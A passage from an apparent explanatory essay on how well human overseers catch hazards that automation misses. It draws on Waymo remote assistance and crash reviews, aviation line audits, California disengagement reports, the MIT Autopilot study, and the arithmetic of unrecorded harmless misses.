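As its software improves, Waymo may have fewer spare staff for such emergencies. The company told the senator that its cars ask fewer questions per mile than they used to, and that it will adjust its staffing accordingly. If it employs only enough people for ordinary days, a power cut or earthquake will produce a larger surge of questions relative to the staff available. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Reuters in a report carried by Cyprus Mail that the government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. More staff would help only while the cars could reach them, and the San Francisco power cut also disrupted mobile networks.

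### When stopping is dangerous

A car that stops to ask for help needs to be able to wait safely. One rainy morning in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that it stopped in the right-hand lane, about 30 metres beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it. After 2 minutes and 18 seconds, a Honda SUV tried to pass and collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two of its passengers reported back pain but declined to go to hospital.

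An agent who answers in seconds would have had time to respond, but it is not publicly known whether the car asked for help. The car had stopped because it was not allowed to continue, so advice might not have been enough. Waymo's tool for moving a car slowly onto the shoulder would not have worked there either. A human driver who had taken the wrong ramp would have driven to the next exit.

Whether a car should wait for advice depends on how dangerous it is to stand still. In another invented example, a car at a dark junction has a 5 in 10,000 chance of a crash if it goes ahead on its own, and 0.5 in 10,000 if a person checks first. Standing at the junction adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 per minute, so asking is safer only if the answer arrives within 4.5 minutes. On a freeway, where standing still might be ten times as dangerous, the limit would be 27 seconds. The 10-minute wait in the queueing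 example would make asking more dangerous than going ahead without advice.

Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026, each serious enough to injure somebody or set off an airbag.

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Somebody else crashed into a moving Waymo in another way | 12 |
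| Other vehicles crashed without hitting the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

The Waymo car could probably have done little to prevent most of these crashes. Half of the 48 rear-end crashes happened while the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light. Where Waymo might have been partly at fault, the reviewers found that its cars had almost always been too cautious, usually stopping in the wrong place or for too long. The clearest exception was a car that hit a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 mph to 6 mph.

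Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in this period, so 78 serious crashes, most of them caused by others, is a good record. But the review relies mainly on Waymo's own crash reports and leaves out other kinds of harm, such as a delayed ambulance. It also does not count how often a car stopped because its software could not determine how to proceed and then drove on safely, so nobody can calculate the risk of such a stop.

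Sometimes a car has to choose between two dangerous fallbacks. In San Francisco in 2023, another vehicle struck a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over after a crash normally protects passengers and other traffic, but here it was dangerous because the car acted as if the road beneath it were clear. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

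Staying put would have been right in the Cruise case, but it was wrong in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, when a teenager got out of a moving Waymo car. The car braked hard but ran over the teenager's foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted the car off. A bystander could have told the two situations apart at a glance. A remote agent might have too, but only with a view under the car or a description from someone at the scene.

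These cases raise doubts about the promise that a car will reach a safe state, which engineers call a minimal risk condition, if nobody answers. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for this condition, since a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has arguably failed to reach it. He says such a car should arguably be classified at Level 3, where the automation may still need a person to take over, instead of Level 4, where it is supposed to handle its own failures.

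### What the person adds

The car does most of the detecting, even though a person gives the answer. When a car asks an agent about a flooded road, it has already detected the water, and the agent only has to judge whether the car can cross it. The agent detects a hazard only when they recognise a danger that the car would otherwise have driven into. This must happen sometimes, but none of the seven companies told the senator how often its staff intervene, and in most of the public cases something went wrong.

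The agents' documented work is closer to graceful degradation. They suggest a way around an obstacle, arrange a tow truck or talk to the police after a collision. Stopping limits the immediate danger, and a quick answer keeps the stop from creating a new one, but the quick answer is less dependable than the stop. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that San Francisco's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said at the hearing that firefighters can ask Waymo to move a stalled car, but they cannot always get through, and sometimes the remote operator cannot move it. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move one, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*.

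Firefighters and police officers at the scene don't depend on the car's cameras and can report a hazard the car never asked about, provided someone answers their call. A California law required robotaxi companies to provide, by July 2026, a hotline that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. But Waymo told the San Francisco hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The company will need enough separate hotline staff to meet the 30-second limit even when hundreds of cars need help.

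## Counts of how often people catch what automation misses

Accident files leave out most of the cases where a person successfully caught a problem, so several groups have tried to count what happens on ordinary flights and drives. People usually do well in these counts, but much of what the groups count is not a person noticing a hazard that the automation missed.

### Forty-nine million interventions

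In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues argue that aviation collects large amounts of data on failures and very little on successes. They compare this to a problem from the Second World War, when planners had the opposite gap in their data because they saw only the aircraft that returned. The planners wanted to put armour where these aircraft had bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that aircraft hit in the other places had not come back, so those places needed the armour.

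In a talk the same year, Holbrook (2019), in *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, put a rough size on the missing successes. Airliners made about 244 million departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016 and had 388 accidents. If human error played a part in 80% of these, it contributed to 310. Pilots also manage malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights:

0.20 × 244 million ≈ 48.8 million

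That makes about 157,000 flights with a managed malfunction for every accident involving human error. Holbrook calls the calculation a thought experiment, and the result is an extrapolation, not a count. The 20% comes from the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of regulators, manufacturers, airlines and researchers. It used results from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record what the crew must deal with. The observers recorded a malfunction as a "threat" on 20% of 9,155 flights. Holbrook's estimate assumes that these flights were typical of the rest.

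It also doesn't show what would have happened if the crew had done nothing. In an audit, a threat is an event outside the crew's influence that needs their attention if they are to keep their safety margins, so it need not be close to causing an accident. If only one malfunction in 10,000 would have led to an accident without the crew, crews would still have prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, more than 12 times the number that happened. Pilots could therefore prevent more accidents than they cause even if very few malfunctions would otherwise lead to one, but nobody has measured what fraction would.

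### Announced faults and unexpected ones

The 20% figure doesn't separate malfunctions that pilots noticed unaided from those the aircraft reported to them. The working group explains that engineers understand most failures well and cover them with backup equipment or written procedures. A crew that follows the right checklist after a warning has helped, but the automation detected the failure.

Klinect's *LOSA Data Analysis* gives a finer breakdown for one airline. A threat counts as mismanaged if it led to a crew mistake.

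| Threat from the aircraft | Share of flights | Share mismanaged |
|---|---|---|
| Known defect that affected the flight | 36% | 8% |
| Malfunction the crew did not expect | 20% | 13% |
| Automation event or anomaly | 5% | 6% |

The most common threat was thus a defect that the airline already knew about and had put off repairing. The second row, unexpected malfunctions, can include faults that a sensor found before the crew did. In the example that Klinect works through, an amber fault light for the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine, came on while the aircraft was taxiing. The flight engineer saw the light, and the crew tried resetting the switch, agreed that an air inlet door was probably not quite shut, and took off without running the required checklist. The light stayed on until they landed. The observer classed this as an unexpected malfunction and as mismanaged. Klinect does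 not divide the airline's 96 unexpected malfunctions into those with a warning and those without.

Crews also had time to deal with many of these problems. *Defensive Flying for Pilots* (Merritt and Klinect, 2006) reports on more than 4,500 audited flights at 25 airlines. Threats from within the airline's own operation included malfunctions, late paperwork and loading mistakes, and 73% of these threats appeared before take-off. A crew at the gate can call a mechanic, whereas the captain of Qantas 72 had to respond to a dive within seconds.

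Failures that the designers did not anticipate and that have no checklist are the closest match to hazards outside a shield's model. The working group mentions a British Airways Boeing 777 whose engines both lost thrust on the final approach to Heathrow in January 2008. Investigators called this unprecedented and credited the crew with keeping the wings level until the aircraft hit the ground. Some of the group's interviewees feared that such failures were becoming more common as aircraft systems became more interconnected. But the group's figures for this category come from accident and incident reports, not from the observed flights, so they have the same gap as the investigation files.

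### A third person in the cockpit

The audits' error counts are a better measure of what people miss, because observers record the crew's own errors, such as a wrong altitude setting or a skipped checklist item, whether or not the pilots notice them. Merritt and Klinect report that crews failed to detect or did not respond to about 45% of these errors, and that they managed about 90% of threats without making a mistake as a result.

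These figures measure different things, and pilots may have noticed some of the errors and left them uncorrected because they didn't matter. Even so, the contrast fits the distinction between announced and unannounced problems. A storm on the radar or a call from a controller draws the crew's attention, while a wrong setting usually doesn't. Only about a quarter of errors led to a further error or put the aircraft in an undesirable state, such as off its altitude, so a crew could overlook many of them and still have an uneventful flight.

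A detection rate on its own is a poor guide to safety. Klinect describes an airline that made improvements between two audits. The share of flights with a checklist error fell from 50% to 24%, and unstable approaches to landing fell from 11% to 4%. Yet the share of errors that crews missed or left alone rose from 38% to 61%. The last figure may be a mistake in Klinect's slides, since everything else improved. If it is correct, the airline may have got rid of the obvious errors and left the subtle ones.

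Holbrook and colleagues tried to find successes without relying on anyone to notice them. They took recorded data from 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet, and used a machine-learning program to identify which earlier states tended to precede the excess speed. They then looked for the same warning signs in the flights that were not too fast at 1,000 feet. In one of these, the pilot had reset the target speed in time, and in another the pilot had slowed the descent.

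This method could produce counts, but someone has to choose the bad outcome first, much as a shield's designer lists forbidden states. Counting every departure from the plan would not work. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million flights into American airports, of which only 12.4% fully followed the height and route of the published arrival procedure. Most of the deviations were presumably routine adjustments rather than rescues.

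Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023), in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, studied accidents in which pilots had prevented a worse outcome, including Qantas 72. They found that pilots adapted standard procedures to the circumstances and invented solutions to new problems by trial and error. They chose these cases because the pilots had "saved the day", so the cases don't show how often pilots succeed. The report lists data on everyday operations among the things that researchers still need.

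### Test drivers in California

California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements every year since 2014. A disengagement happens when the safety driver takes control because of a technical failure or another concern. The California Code of Regulations requires each report to state who initiated the disengagement, such as the software, the test driver or a remote operator, and to describe the cause in plain language.

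Who initiated the handover matters a great deal, because a driver who takes over without a prompt from the software may have caught something it missed. When the software initiates the handover, it has detected its own difficulty, and the driver is only the fallback.

The newest reports cover December 2024 to November 2025. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) gives the combined mileage, but it doesn't give statewide counts of the disengagements that drivers and software each initiated, or summarize the causes. The public total therefore doesn't show how often drivers caught something the software missed.

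Individual companies' rates are also hard to interpret. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, calculated from the filings that Nuro's cars had 244 disengagements in 157,561 miles in 2025, or one every 646 miles. In 2024 they had 103 in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044. The software may have got worse, but Nuro may also have moved to harder streets or told its drivers to take over sooner. A company could improve its figures by telling drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would probably make its testing more dangerous. The DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

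Earlier filings give some idea of the causes. Consumer Watchdog's *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel* describes one from Delphi, a car-parts company whose test cars had 178 disengagements in 3,125 miles. The reasons included roadworks, emergency vehicles, poor lane markings, a traffic light the software failed to detect, and unexpected behaviour by another driver. Some of these are clearly failures of perception, but in other cases the driver could have taken over as a precaution when the software would have handled the situation.

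The DMV plans to replace disengagement reports with other measures, including traffic violations, immobilised cars, and hard braking on faster roads. A braking event would count if the car slowed by at least 3 metres per second while decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Sensors can record this without relying on the driver's judgment, but the measure would still leave out hazards for which nobody braked. The current reports also exclude cars in commercial service, which need a different permit, so they would not cover most of the Waymo incidents described earlier.

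### Tesla drivers and the missing failures

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019), an MIT study, gave an unusually favourable picture of people supervising automation. The researchers recorded drivers using Autopilot, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements, identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them, and judged whether the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time.

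Slashdot's *MIT Study* breaks down a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. Drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% and responded promptly in 4.5%, and the remaining 4.9% were "other". The researchers found no slow responses and no missed hazards. According to Consumer Watchdog's *Tesla Autopilot Most Often Used For Highway-Speed Driving, MIT Researchers Say*, the car initiated only about 0.5% of the disengagements in MIT's data.

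Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", whereas on the test track more than a quarter of drivers hit an obstacle they were looking at. At least part of the difference arises because the researchers searched for tricky situations at moments when Autopilot disengaged. A driver who failed to notice a cyclist drifting towards the lane would have had no reason to disengage, and if the cyclist then drifted back, the episode would not have been among the 18,928. A complete miss could enter the sample only if something else ended the Autopilot session at about the same time.

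The drivers covered 323,384 miles, about 112,500 of them (34.8%) on Autopilot. A hazard that arises once in a million miles would have had about an 11% chance of appearing in that Autopilot distance.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive* makes further objections. The researchers recruited owners partly through online forums, including some popular with Tesla enthusiasts, who may have wanted the car to do well. They screened the short-term participants, who drove MIT's own cars, and gave them more training than an ordinary buyer gets. The data contained no crashes, and the paper had not been peer-reviewed. The article's writer, Edward Niedermeyer, acknowledges that he had been in a dispute with Fridman, but these objections do not depend on it.

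Fridman and colleagues warned that vigilance might fall over longer periods. They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections might have kept drivers alert by showing them its limits. If so, those drivers' record in 2019 would be a poor guide to how people supervise today's more capable cars.

A later study used data from the same MIT project to examine where drivers looked around the time of 290 disengagements that they had initiated. Electrek reports that the study found drivers paid noticeably less attention to the road when Autopilot was on. This makes it harder to believe that the drivers missed nothing, but it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier study, because drivers can look away without missing a hazard.

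### Fewer injuries with nobody at the wheel

The best safety figures for automated cars come from cars with no supervising driver. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. The researchers, who include Waymo employees, found that the driverless cars had significantly fewer crashes with injuries, with serious injuries and with airbag deployments. Injury crashes between vehicles at junctions were 96% less common.

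This is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on average. It doesn't measure what a supervisor would add, because the people in the comparison were driving, not supervising. It also shows little about rare hazards that the software doesn't represent, because the average mostly reflects common types of crash.

In an invented example, human drivers have 300 injury crashes in 100 million miles, 297 from ordinary causes such as distraction and misjudged gaps and three from strange hazards. An automated car has 45 over the same distance, 30 from ordinary causes and 15 from strange hazards. Its total is 85% lower, although it has five times as many crashes from strange hazards. Replacing human drivers with this car would still prevent many injuries. But anyone who took the 85% as a measure of how well the car handles the unexpected would be badly wrong, and might remove a backup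 that could have prevented some of the 15 crashes.

A comparison of injury counts leaves out the many failures in which nobody is hurt. Examples include the empty Waymo car that a flood swept away in San Antonio and the 11 drives into closed freeway lanes in autumn 2026.

### The hazards nobody writes down

If neither the person nor the machine notices a hazard, and it does no harm, nobody records it. For example, a drone may pass a metre from an unseen cable and deliver its parcel, and the operator logs a normal flight. Without these cases, researchers know how many hazards people caught but can't calculate the detection rate, because they don't know the total.

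Suppose a test driver meets 1,000 hazards that the car's software has missed. The driver notices 500 and takes over each time, and the company logs 500 successful interventions. The other 500 go unnoticed, but a missed hazard usually causes no harm because the pedestrian steps back or the other car brakes. If 2% of those 500 cause a crash, the company records 10 failures and never learns of the other 490. The driver caught 50% of the hazards but appears from the log to have caught 98% (500 of 510).

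In general:

apparent success rate = d / (d + (1 − d) · h)

Here d is the share of hazards that the person catches, and h is the share of missed hazards that do harm. With h at 2%, even a very poor overseer looks good:

| Hazards really caught | Apparent success rate | Crashes per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.8% | 2 |
| 50% | 98.0% | 10 |
| 20% | 92.6% | 16 |

The overseer who misses half of the hazards has five times as many crashes as the one who misses a tenth, but their apparent success rates differ by less than two percentage points. Crash counts would distinguish them if both had met the same number of hazards. In practice, nobody knows how many hazards each met, and one of them may have driven on quieter roads.

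By the same arithmetic, if only 2% of hazards do harm when nobody reacts, the driver's 500 interventions prevented about 10 crashes. Holbrook's 48.8 million flights likewise can't be counted as 48.8 million rescues. Accident files understate how well people catch hazards because they omit the successes, while intervention logs overstate it because they omit the harmless misses. Combining the two still leaves out the harmless misses, so the errors don't cancel.

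One way to estimate the missing number is to have a second person look for hazards independently, as the observers in the cockpit audits do with errors. Suppose an overseer logs 50 hazards during a week of driving. A reviewer who has not seen the log watches the recordings and finds 60, of which 30 are also in the log. The overseer caught half of the hazards that the reviewer found, so if that holds for the rest, the total is:

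50 × 60 / 30 = 100

Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations in the same way. The method fails when both people tend to miss the same things, which is likely if they watch the same video. If the week also included 100 hazards that neither could see, such as clean panes of glass, the calculation would still show the overseer catching 50% of the hazards, when the true figure was 25%.
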